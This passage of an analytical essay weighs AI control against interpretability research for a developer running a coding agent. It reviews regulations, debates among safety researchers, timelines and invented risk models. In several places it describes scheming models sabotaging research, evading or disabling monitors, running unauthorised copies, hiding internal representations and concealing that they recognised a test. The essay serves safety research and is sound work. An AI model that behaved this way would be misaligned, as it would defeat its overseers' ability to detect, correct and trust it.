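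The wider claim of a trend among several companies has less support, because the shift that Seth and Sankarapu document took place at one company, Google DeepMind. They would need comparable evidence from OpenAI or another large developer.

Google DeepMind has continued to work on interpretability. In June 2026, Engels, McDougall, Chughtai and 11 co-authors published a paper from a collaboration that included its interpretability team. The team has also published a fifth informal research update and released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models. Outside researchers can use these tools to study mechanisms in detail, work to which the team now gives less priority.

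Anthropic is a less clear-cut exception than the claim suggests. It writes that its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models to make unsafe behaviour easier to detect, which sounds much like the pragmatic programme. The team still does more basic research, including a study of an internal "workspace" that holds thoughts that don't appear in a model's output. Practical interpretability therefore seems healthy at both large developers, but one now puts less effort into the search for complete explanations, which is a loss for the company that wants to rule out a hidden aim in its coding agent.

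### What laws and the White House accord ask for

Rules can change these incentives by requiring a particular kind of evidence. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the White House accord of September 2026 call for evidence about both the model and its safeguards, but in different proportions.

| Rule or commitment | About the model | About the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Evaluations, including adversarial tests | Measures to reduce risk, and cybersecurity |
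| California's SB 53 | Assessment of capabilities that could cause a catastrophe | A published account of how the developer manages risk, including when it uses models internally |
| White House accord | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | Internal and external checks that the company's controls work |

Seth and Sankarapu judge that developers can meet Article 55 with behavioural tests and documents, although some of the relevant claims concern the model's internals. They think outside evaluators could partly close this gap if they had secure access to the models. They also criticise Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to interpret its output correctly, because it sets no standard for how faithful the interpretation must be. They read Article 14 as requiring evidence about the model. But human oversight is itself a safeguard, and it works poorly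 if the overseer misreads the output, so the article seems to require evidence about both the model and the safeguard.

They criticise SB 53 more strongly. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required outside judgements of safety and a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it. They say SB 53 kept the earlier bill's concern with catastrophic risk but replaced those requirements with disclosure and incident reporting. Checking a developer's claims about catastrophic capabilities would require access that no outside evaluator routinely has. The law does touch on control, since large developers have to describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets round its oversight, but a description is much weaker evidence than red-team results.

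The accord leans furthest towards safeguards. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers, of which only the first is directly about the model. In that layer, companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and make sure that the models do not hack into systems. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check in the third, and a board committee oversees everything in the fourth.

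Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal force, though its text allows that laws may follow. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed that each will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls due to be announced in December include monitoring models' alignment in critical areas, which is some evidence against the idea that governments have lost interest in alignment.

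Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to collect internal evidence as well, starting with a voluntary trial. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that disables parts of the model. A verifier would repeat all three in a sealed computing environment, judge the results against thresholds fixed in advance, and publish them even if they fell short. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments are feasible now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of tests is not feasible on the largest models. They hope that by 2028 a developer could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit of this kind in its submission under the EU AI Act.

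In business, "controls" are any procedures a company uses to keep its operations in order, and auditors usually check that staff follow them. The accord's auditors could confirm that the coding agent's monitor covers every session, that its records are complete and that staff answer its alarms. These checks would be useful, but a company could pass them without anyone ever having tried to get past the monitor.

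## Is control the better hedge?

If the company with the coding agent can afford only one more safety team, it has to choose whether that team strengthens the safeguards or studies the agent's internals. Safety researchers have argued about this choice since Redwood Research made its case for control in January 2024. Supporters of control now expect less of AI companies than they did then, and one of the best-known interpretability researchers now expects less of interpretability.

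### The case for control

Redwood Research presents control as a second line of defence behind alignment, so a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. It also argues that control needs no scientific breakthrough, because researchers already know how to test a safeguard with a red team, repair it and test it again. Redwood therefore suggested that a developer with two safety teams should put the more competent one in charge of control, at least for dangerous systems that arrive within about eight years.

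Redwood thought that if a control evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the true figure would probably be 5–20%, because the red team might miss an attack or the model might sabotage the measurement. Even 20% would be a great improvement if the model would usually cause a catastrophe without safeguards, but it would still be far from safe.

Supporters also expect developers to use models they don't trust. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said that many researchers want to measure the risk of misalignment but have no plan for what to do if the answer is "maybe" or "yes". He would be surprised if developers could get their estimate of the chance of scheming below 5% before models become dangerous. A developer with a careless competitor might deploy a model that could be scheming anyway, and control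 would give the developer some protection.

People could use untrusted models for safety research, and UK AISI gives this as a reason to fund control. Developers may come to rely on AI systems for alignment research, and a system that can do such research may also be able to cause catastrophic harm.

### How aligned does a model need to be?

Mark Xu, then working mainly on alignment, made a related argument in October 2024 in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*. He treats alignment as a matter of degree and focuses on how aligned models are and how aligned they need to be for the work people give them. Alignment research makes models more aligned, while control reduces how aligned they need to be.

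The company's agent might be aligned enough to fix small bugs that an engineer checks, but not to rewrite the monitoring code on its own. If an engineer who understands that code has to approve every change, the same agent may be safe enough to do the rewrite, even though its aims are no better.

Xu compares a developer that neglects control to a hedge fund that interviews people carefully and makes the office pleasant, but lets staff take its trading strategies home on a USB stick. Other funds would think this foolish. The fund should obviously both look for disloyal staff and make disloyalty harder.

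From this, and from how few people were then working on control, Xu guessed that the best split of researchers between alignment and control was close to even. He thought an alignment researcher reading his post had about a 45% chance of doing more good in control. Control is less neglected now, which weakens part of his case. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report on an April conference with 200 participants, describes control-like systems in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument about how aligned models need to be still holds, because it does not depend on how many people work on control.

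Approval helps only if the person giving it can tell good work from bad. An engineer can usually check a change to monitoring code, but a new theory of how to align systems more intelligent than people is much harder to check.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025) centres on that difficulty. He starts with a simplified future in two stages. In the first, AI systems of roughly human ability can greatly speed up research. In the second, superintelligence is far more capable than people and, in his view, very likely to kill or permanently disempower them unless someone has already solved its alignment.

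Control research deals with deliberate subversion by early systems. Wentworth thinks 2–20% is a sensible range for the chance that such a system schemes successfully, but he believes most of the danger comes from later systems, which control does not aim to handle. Shlegeris replied that preventing early models from escaping or sabotaging research seems robustly good, and that the critique did not persuade him to give control less than about 20% of all safety effort. Others added that an early failure could make the later stage worse, for example if a model sabotaged experiments that later alignment work relied on. A risk of 2–20% would justify a lot of work in any field. Shlegeris's reply supports giving control a share of safety effort, but it does not show that control should come first.

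Wentworth then describes the route to disaster he considers typical. A developer asks its early system how to align a superintelligence, and the system produces slop, his term for work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking a catastrophe, so the developer accepts it and goes ahead.

This can happen even if the early system isn't scheming. It may have learned that people reward arguments for ideas they already like. A commenter asked why a system that made checkable breakthroughs in physics or biology would produce slop about alignment. Wentworth answered that when evaluators can't easily check an answer, training rewards whatever appeals to their biases. This is a problem for interpretability too, because a tool could correctly show that a model was not scheming without showing that its research was right.

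The best reply is that slop becomes much harder to deal with if the model is also scheming, because the model can then put its errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, although he acknowledged that researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes. He considers getting good research out of an honest model worthwhile but separate, so Wentworth's main scenario falls outside his definition of control.

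Control researchers have since begun to study part of the problem that Wentworth said they ignored, though they have not solved it. At the April 2026 conference, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research discussed "fitness seekers", models whose main goal is to score well on the current task. *ControlConf 2026* lists sloppy work on hard-to-check tasks among the ways such models could cause a catastrophe.

Wentworth also doubts that lessons from early systems will carry over to later ones. He imagines a system whose reasoning resembles the written record of a whole society. People could not read it all, and the members' stated intentions would be a poor guide to what the society did. In his view, adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence doesn't help, because each generation would have to solve alignment for the next.

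Supporters reply that people may not have to align superintelligence themselves. In the discussion of Xu's post, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's case with Shlegeris, proposed that developers first aim for models that outperform the best human experts and are aligned well enough for people to defer to them on what to do next. He thought it would be difficult but not impossible to be 95% confident of reaching that target, using huge amounts of AI labour. This is a smaller task than aligning a superintelligence, but someone would still have to establish that the models deserved such trust, which a control evaluation can't do.

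### What the disagreement turns on

One reader of Wentworth's critique put invented numbers on the two stages. If $a$ is the risk of catastrophe from early AI and $b$ is the risk from later AI, the chance of surviving both is

$$(1-a)(1-b).$$

The first three rows of the table use that reader's figures. The last row adds the possibility that control also improves safety research by stopping early models from sabotaging it.

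| Extra spending | Risk from early AI | Risk from later AI | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |
| $1 billion on control, which also improves safety research | 5% | 98% | 1.90% |

The reader concluded that both kinds of work deserve billions. But in these figures, the same money increases the chance of survival 18 times as much when spent on alignment as when spent on control, which supports Wentworth on priorities. Control matches alignment only if it also reduces the later risk, which depends on whether sabotage, rather than honest error, would otherwise have spoiled the research. The figures also assume that later AI is extremely dangerous. If the risk from later AI were below 10%, and each billion dollars still roughly doubled the odds of surviving the stage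 it was spent on, control would be the better purchase even without the benefit in the last row.

About eight months after the critique, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified the crux of their disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth's reasons include that scheming may not arise by default, that copies of a model may fail to cooperate, and that simply reading a model's reasoning may still work well enough.

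The evidence since then is mixed. According to *ControlConf 2026*, OpenAI had not observed scheming in its internal coding agents, though it had detected other misbehaviour. That fits Wentworth's view, but a model that was good at scheming would also go unnoticed. His hope for written reasoning looks weaker, because when Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test, it mostly did not mention it.

Wentworth and Xu also disagree about how to choose research under uncertainty. Wentworth thinks work that doesn't address a bottleneck is close to useless, and that researchers know enough to see where the bottlenecks are. Xu doubts that anyone can reliably predict the bottlenecks just by thinking about the problem, so he sees value in removing several possible ones. Xu's caution seems right when the systems don't exist yet, but it supports work on slop as much as work on control.

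### False comfort and faster deployment

Other critics think control could do harm. Responding to Xu, Wei Dai argued that better control makes AI more economically useful, which speeds up the race between developers and makes a pause harder. Greenblatt doubted the effect was large. He guessed that if everyone who might do control research worked on AI capabilities instead, progress might speed up by about 5%, and that control research itself would speed it up far less.

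He was more sympathetic to the worry that success with early models would make developers overconfident about later ones, though he expected a developer that wanted to press on to find some excuse anyway. He still thought the worry was a reason to put more effort into evaluation methods than into new safeguards, so that it would be fairly clear when the safeguards stopped working. This is a good argument for control evaluations in particular, since a developer that only adds safeguards may not notice when they become inadequate.

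Jan Kulveit argues more broadly in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025) that control could prevent an accident that might have alarmed people into taking serious action. He expects that if alignment is going badly, governments and other institutions would usually stop an early rogue system even without control, after it had caused a visible accident. He compares control to a dam that can hold back a ten-year flood but not a fifty-year one. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the large flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

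A supporter of control replied that a capable schemer would avoid visible accidents. It might sabotage research or run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, and without safeguards nobody would find out until it was too late. Control would provide the warning in such cases. Kulveit expects a smoother range of incidents, because he thinks even quite intelligent models will make mistakes when trying to be stealthy.

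Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are some evidence against relying on accidents as warnings, since one of them went unnoticed for at least six months.

In *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?*, Cappelen and colleagues give a general version of the objection. They assume that AI will inevitably fail, that a more powerful system will do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. On those assumptions, safety work does more harm than good on average. The argument applies to interpretability as well as control, because interpretability could also give a developer the confidence to build a more powerful system. But it depends on failure being inevitable, and Greenblatt hopes to avoid failure by handing over to trustworthy models.

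### When models outgrow their overseers

Redwood Research itself says that control will not work for arbitrarily powerful models. Oversight depends on people and the weaker models they trust, and at some point neither will be able to check what the most capable model is doing.

Control could become much less effective sooner if models start to work differently. Aryan Bhatt warned at the April conference that many current techniques will become obsolete or need major changes if developers can no longer read models' reasoning, or if models keep learning while in use. A reader of one of Shlegeris's 2026 essays said that models are getting better at hacking, and that many monitors and other safeguards are open to attack.

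Supporters reply that a temporary defence is enough if people use the time well. Developers could study dangerous models directly, use them to do safety research and build a stronger case for slowing down. Shlegeris also thinks control would reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admits the term is vague.

Wei Dai instead expects developers to use the time to have controlled models design the controls for more powerful ones, which would prolong the same situation and make it more fragile. Oliver Habryka, another critic in the discussion of Xu's post, wanted supporters to explain how controlled models would help to bring about a global moratorium or solve the hard parts of alignment. Greenblatt's plan for a handover partly answers him, but it depends on developers choosing to follow it. Developers have little reason to avoid control now just because it expires,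 but any developer with no plan for what comes next is open to strong criticism.

### If a company catches a model

Redwood's 2024 case for AI control counted catching a model misbehaving as a win. It argued that clear evidence of a serious problem would make a developer far more likely to shut the model down until the developer had a credible solution.

Kulveit was sceptical and expected a company to issue a bland statement that its safety systems had worked as designed, because the full details could threaten the company's survival. Redwood researchers later took this possibility seriously in *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, where they told planners to consider developers that knowingly deploy scheming models, including the extreme case where evidence of scheming has no direct value.

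Even then, the company is better off with safeguards than without them, since they can prevent the next attempt as well. A caught attempt also gives researchers a real example to investigate. Shlegeris stands by his earlier argument about catching models but regrets how little research has followed. He especially wants to know how a developer can turn individual catches into evidence that convinces other people.

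In the 80,000 Hours interview he described about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, that together would probably remove much of the risk from models able to replace AI researchers. But he expected companies to have the time or appetite to adopt fewer of them than he had previously thought. *ControlConf 2026* reports a similar hypothesis from the opening talk, that the main constraint is how much capability companies will give up for safety rather than a shortage of techniques.

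By June 2026, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris had become less keen on relying on a few concerned employees to implement techniques that require little sacrifice, and more interested in pushing companies to accept larger sacrifices. He expected companies to impose AI takeover risks of around 10% or 20% a year.

This change weakens the original case for control, which stressed how much researchers could achieve without a breakthrough. Their work does little good if companies don't use the results. But Shlegeris also argues for control on the grounds that outsiders can check it more reliably than alignment. This matters more if outsiders have to put pressure on companies.

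### The case for interpretability

Under control, a developer guards against a model without knowing its aims. Interpretability might eventually show whether the model is trustworthy, and the developer could then relax safeguards that slow down useful work or have good reason to keep them. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda sets out and then criticises the usual argument for this, which is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computations would probably be much harder.

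Interpretability might also help researchers correct the cause of a problem. If safeguards stop the coding agent from disabling its monitor, the company knows only that the agent tried. Researchers who can find out why may be able to change the training that led to the attempt. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations helped researchers trace the model's odd switches between languages to faulty training data.

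The third advantage is that interpretability could remain useful after safeguards fail. A method that revealed a model's aims would not require people to out-plan the model, so it might still work on systems that no red team could match. Supporters of control need something like this too, because Greenblatt's plan ends with people deferring to AI systems, and knowing when that is safe would require evidence that the systems are trustworthy. His sketch of how to get such evidence includes some interpretability, experiments on many deliberately misaligned models, and tests on questions where people already know the answer.

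These advantages depend on a science that isn't fully developed yet. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural methods will provide them for superintelligence without a major breakthrough. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". He still wants people to invest in interpretability as one defence among several, and he acknowledges that large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

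*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) had made a harsher case earlier, arguing that almost anything people want to do with interpretability, including countering deception, can probably be done better without it. In the discussion of Nanda's post, a control researcher described being dismayed for several years by "unreasonable levels of emphasis" on interpretability as a safety strategy. The researcher also argued that evidence from a model's internals may not convince other people that the model is deceptive, and does little to help developers safely use a model they already know is scheming.

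Another comment claimed that no explanation of a model's internals had accounted for more than about 20–50% of the small part it tried to explain. That figure predates the advances of 2026, but gaps in current audits suggest the complaint about reliability still holds. The complaint about emphasis is harder to assess because nobody has published comparable spending figures for the two fields. It was also never a case for abandoning work on internals. In the discussion of Xu's post, a researcher from the Redwood team regretted having focused so heavily on control methods that ignore a model's internals, and wanted more work on methods that use them.

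The safeguards are the safer choice for the company's extra team while people can still match the agent in a red-team exercise. The team could find and repair weaknesses within months, and the repairs would be useful whether the agent was scheming, careless or overeager. Interpretability would be more valuable if it succeeded, because the company could then find out whether it still needed to guard the agent at all.

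## How do timing and shared weaknesses change the best split?

The choice between safeguards and interpretability depends partly on whether both would fail against the same agents and partly on how soon dangerous models arrive. A small calculation shows how much each factor matters. All its figures are invented, so its ranking of the two options is less useful than seeing which figures could reverse that ranking.

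Suppose that the company withdraws its coding agent if an alignment audit finds a harmful hidden aim, and that an agent whose aim goes undetected will attempt serious harm. The remaining risk is

$$R = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{missed}).$$

If these probabilities are 10%, 50% and 30%, the risk is 1.5%.

### Two defences against the same agent

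The third probability applies only to agents that have already fooled an audit, and they may be better than average at fooling monitors too. Imagine 1,000 companies in this position, 100 of which have a misaligned agent. Audits miss 50 of those 100 agents, and the safeguards would fail against 30 of the 100. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, about 15 of those 30 agents also got past their audits, which gives the 1.5%.

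But perhaps every agent skilled enough to beat the safeguards also fooled its audit. Then all 30 are among the 50 that audits missed, so the safeguards fail in 60% of the cases where the company depends on them, and the risk is 3%. A company that multiplies the average failure rates of its audits and safeguards could therefore be wrong about the risk by a factor of two, even if it measured both rates accurately.

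Suppose that in this worst case, one unit of effort could reduce either the share of missed agents from 50% to 40% or safeguard failure from 60% to 45%.

| Result of the effort | Misaligned agents that audits miss | Safeguard failure among missed agents | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 3% |
| Better audits | 40% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Better safeguards | 50% | 45% | 2.25% |
| Better audits, which catch only agents that would have beaten the safeguards | 40% | 50% | 2% |
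| Better audits, which catch only agents that the safeguards would have stopped | 40% | 75% | 3% |

In the second and third rows, safeguards do slightly better than audits because they reduce their factor by a quarter, while audits reduce theirs by a fifth. The ranking depends only on these proportional reductions, so it would be the same if the chance of misalignment were 1% or 50%. Audits would do better if the same effort brought the missed share below 37.5%, or if the safeguards team could not get the failure rate down to 48%.

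This also explains why early progress in interpretability reduces risk so little. The natural language autoencoder more than quadrupled the success rate of Anthropic's automated auditors but reduced their misses by only about a tenth. Improving an audit from catching 80% of hidden aims to 90% would halve the misses and therefore the risk.

The last two rows show that it also matters which agents the better audit catches. If it catches the most skilled ones, it is a better investment than safeguards. If it catches only clumsy agents that the safeguards would have stopped, the company gains nothing, even though its audit statistics improve. The company also gains nothing from safeguards that get better only at stopping agents an audit would have found.

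### Signals that serve both purposes

Interpretability can improve safeguards directly, for example when researchers turn a probe they developed for audits into a monitor. If better audits reduce the missed share to 40%, the monitor only has to reduce safeguard failure from 60% to below about 56% for interpretability to become the better investment.

Safeguards can also help interpretability. Real attempts that monitors catch are probably better examples for training a probe than staged ones, and they give researchers specific behaviour to explain.

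But using one signal for both purposes can make the defences fail together. Suppose a probe would catch half of the attempts that currently get past the safeguards. Safeguard failure would fall from 60% to 30%, and the risk from 3% to 1.5%. Now suppose the company had already used this probe in its audit and cleared the agent partly because the probe detected nothing. The agents that pass such an audit are mostly ones the probe can't read, so adding it to the monitor might catch almost none of their attempts. The risk would stay close to 3% while the company believed it was 1.5%.

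Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because a feature missing from the dictionary is also missing from every audit and monitor built on it. Barez and colleagues also foresee an arms race in which better interpretability increases the pressure on models to become hard to inspect. A model that learned to hide its internal representations could defeat both audits and internal monitors.

They recommend using several independent safeguards of different kinds and testing them against adversaries who know them fully. Developers should also keep checking how interpretability tools perform on live data, and systems should fall back on cautious behaviour when a tool malfunctions. The company could go further by reserving some internal signals for monitoring and never using them in audits. This would weaken its audits somewhat, but an agent that passed them would still face monitoring based on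 signals the audits hadn't used. Safeguards that don't depend on reading the model, such as limits on what the agent can access, are less exposed to this kind of shared failure.

### When the tools come too late

Interpretability tools that aren't ready when dangerous models arrive can't reduce the risk from them. If the tools could at best reduce the missed share to 40%, a possible delay would only widen the safeguards' lead. Supporters of interpretability hope for more than that, so suppose that mature tools would reduce the missed share to 20%, and the risk to 1.2%, while immature tools would achieve nothing. If $q$ is the chance that the tools mature in time, a company that funds interpretability has an expected risk, in per cent, of

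$$R_{\text{interpretability}} = 3 - 1.8q.$$

Better safeguards help immediately but may weaken as models improve. If $r$ is the share of their improvement that remains when dangerous models arrive, a company that funds safeguards has an expected risk of

$$R_{\text{safeguards}} = 3 - 0.75r.$$

Interpretability is the better investment when $q$ is greater than about $0.42r$.

| Chance that the tools mature in time | Risk after funding interpretability | Better investment if the safeguards hold (risk 2.25%) | Better investment if they lose half their improvement (risk 2.63%) |
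|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 20% | 2.64% | Safeguards | Safeguards, barely |
| 40% | 2.28% | Safeguards, barely | Interpretability |
| 60% | 1.92% | Interpretability | Interpretability |

Suppose the tools have a 15% chance of maturing each year. They then have a 39% chance of being ready after three years and a 96% chance after 20. Counting from December 2026, interpretability takes the lead if dangerous models arrive after early 2030. If the safeguards lose half their improvement by the time those models arrive, that date moves forward to about spring 2028.

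### How long is left?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects less time than that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

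Their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share sources. The biggest influence on the forecast was a METR report from early November, which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence. If the METR estimate is wrong, several of the extrapolations could be wrong too.

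OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss provide partly separate evidence. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it to be an assistant, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

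In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. A developer would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the new pace, compared with roughly three or four years at the old one.

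He also expects current alignment auditing methods to become less reliable and models to become more aware of evaluation. If he is right, audits will miss a larger share of misaligned agents unless auditors improve. Some interpretability work will therefore be needed just to keep that share, the second factor in the risk calculation, from rising.

However, the recent pace may not last. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. Also, no particular loss marks the point where a model becomes dangerous.

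In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) more directly measured one skill an AI researcher needs, the ability to design experiments and interpret the results. They gave 20 AI models eight research problems and had the same coding agent run every model's experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

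That growth rate depends on the choice of measure. Without adjusting for the computing power used, the models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the problems to be easy to check and to give quick feedback, features that much research lacks.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports less favourable results on how AI agents choose research. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The agents reached about 26% of the human level at matching the work those researchers cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. They were better at finding promising directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. But a good idea that no human researcher pursued would count against an agent, so the low scores may partly reflect originality.

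Work inside companies provides more direct evidence for a slower pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability also grew far more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. Naam uses little Anthropic data, and the METR report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined.

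However, recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. This gives the company a reason not to rely on slow long-range forecasts, although it does not show that they are wrong.

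In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi takes a position between the fast and slow views, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than this or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Funding one team first

Because the date when dangerous models will arrive is uncertain, the company could fund one team in 2027 and the other from the start of 2028. Using the invented figures, if dangerous models arrive at the end of 2027, starting with safeguards leaves a risk of 2.25% and starting with interpretability leaves 2.73%. If they arrive at the end of 2029, both teams will have had time to work, and interpretability will benefit from the extra year. Assuming the safeguards hold, starting with them then leaves a risk of 1.88%, and starting with interpretability leaves 1.73%.

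If these are the only two possible dates, safeguards should come first when the chance of the earlier one is above about 23%. Estimates from thezvi and from Lifland and colleagues both put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 well above that, although such a system might not be dangerous immediately.

A very long timeline doesn't favour starting with interpretability. If the later date is 20 years away, delaying interpretability work by a year hardly changes the chance that the tools will be ready, so safeguards should come first if the chance of danger in 2027 is above about 2%. The case for starting with interpretability is strongest if the company is fairly confident that danger is around three years away. Mother Jones reports a similar consensus among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, who mostly expect them in a few years, not a few months.

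### Would AI-assisted research help one field more?

AI could also speed up safety research. If it doubled the pace of both interpretability and AI capabilities, dangerous models would arrive in half the time, but interpretability researchers would get just as much done before then. The ranking changes only if the speed-ups differ. Suppose dangerous models were three years away at the old pace, and AI doubles the pace of capabilities but makes interpretability research only 50% faster. The models would arrive in 18 months, after the equivalent of 2.25 years of interpretability research at the old pace. The chance that the tools were ready would fall from 39% to 31%.

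OpenAI expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring. But Pachocki thinks these areas are unlikely to progress fast enough to allow pretraining to speed up as much as it could with AI.

It is harder to say whether AI will help control or interpretability more. Control research resembles the problems in *TasteVal* in that results are quick to check. A red team either gets the dummy data out or does not, so an AI researcher can try an attack, see the result and try again. Interpretability researchers can measure how well a tool reconstructs activations or finds planted aims, but they have no known answer to check against when they look for hidden aims in an ordinary model. Barez and colleagues report that the field still lacks widely accepted benchmarks, and consider it an open question whether an explanation of a model's mechanisms can be objectively right.

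On the other hand, interpretability requires a huge amount of reading and experimentation, and AI could do a lot of it. The more detailed methods also use a lot of computing power, so a researcher who needed less than half as much for each result would be particularly useful for them. AI can't so easily speed up some steps in control, such as getting staff to accept new restrictions or having people attack the safeguards. I think this evidence favours control for quick gains, but I am inferring that from the kinds of work involved, not from a measured comparison.

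A developer would also have to trust the AI doing the research. A successful attack on the safeguards is easy to verify no matter who devised it. But a probe could pass every available test and still fail to detect one particular aim, which might be the AI's own if a misaligned AI built the probe.

Even *TasteVal* has a mild form of this problem. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for cheating with an auditor built on Opus 5.5, and it flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5 or the other current leading models. People confirmed the submissions it did flag, but that check would not reveal cheating the auditor missed.

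### Opportunity costs and the option of waiting

Barez and colleagues warn that overinvesting in interpretability could leave systems less safe overall, for instance by delaying safeguards that would reduce risk sooner. They classify this as a long-term risk, and they classify false confidence in interpretability as a current one. But if dangerous models could arrive in 2027, delaying those safeguards by a year is also a current risk.

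The survey recommends spreading investment across several fields, and suggests that developers put effective safeguards in place while interpretability research continues. It also recommends that funders estimate how much the same resources would improve safety elsewhere before they invest heavily in interpretability. This is sensible but difficult, because the most important figure in the risk calculation is how often safeguards fail against agents that pass an audit, which can't be measured by testing audits and safeguards separately.

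The company could roughly estimate how often its audits and safeguards fail together by planting harmful aims in test models and having those models attack the safeguards. If the safeguards failed much more often against the models that auditors had missed than against the ones they had caught, the two defences would share a weakness. Planted aims may be easier to find than natural ones, so the estimate would probably be optimistic, but it would be better than assuming that the two defences fail independently.

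The opportunity cost also depends on who does the work. An experienced interpretability researcher may not be a good red-teamer or security engineer, so moving people between teams could have a higher opportunity cost than the calculation suggests. New hires and computing power are easier to assign to either kind of work.

Developers could also give interpretability more time by delaying the dangerous models. Pachocki proposes that they agree on limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to reach a specific milestone. One milestone he suggests is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If the milestone required mature interpretability and developers kept to the limits, the tools would be ready before the dangerous models. In the earlier calculation, $q$ would then be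 1, and funding interpretability would reduce the risk to 1.2%.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a limit based on loss alone. A limit would also have to bind competitors, because the company with the coding agent gains little time for interpretability if it waits and another developer does not.
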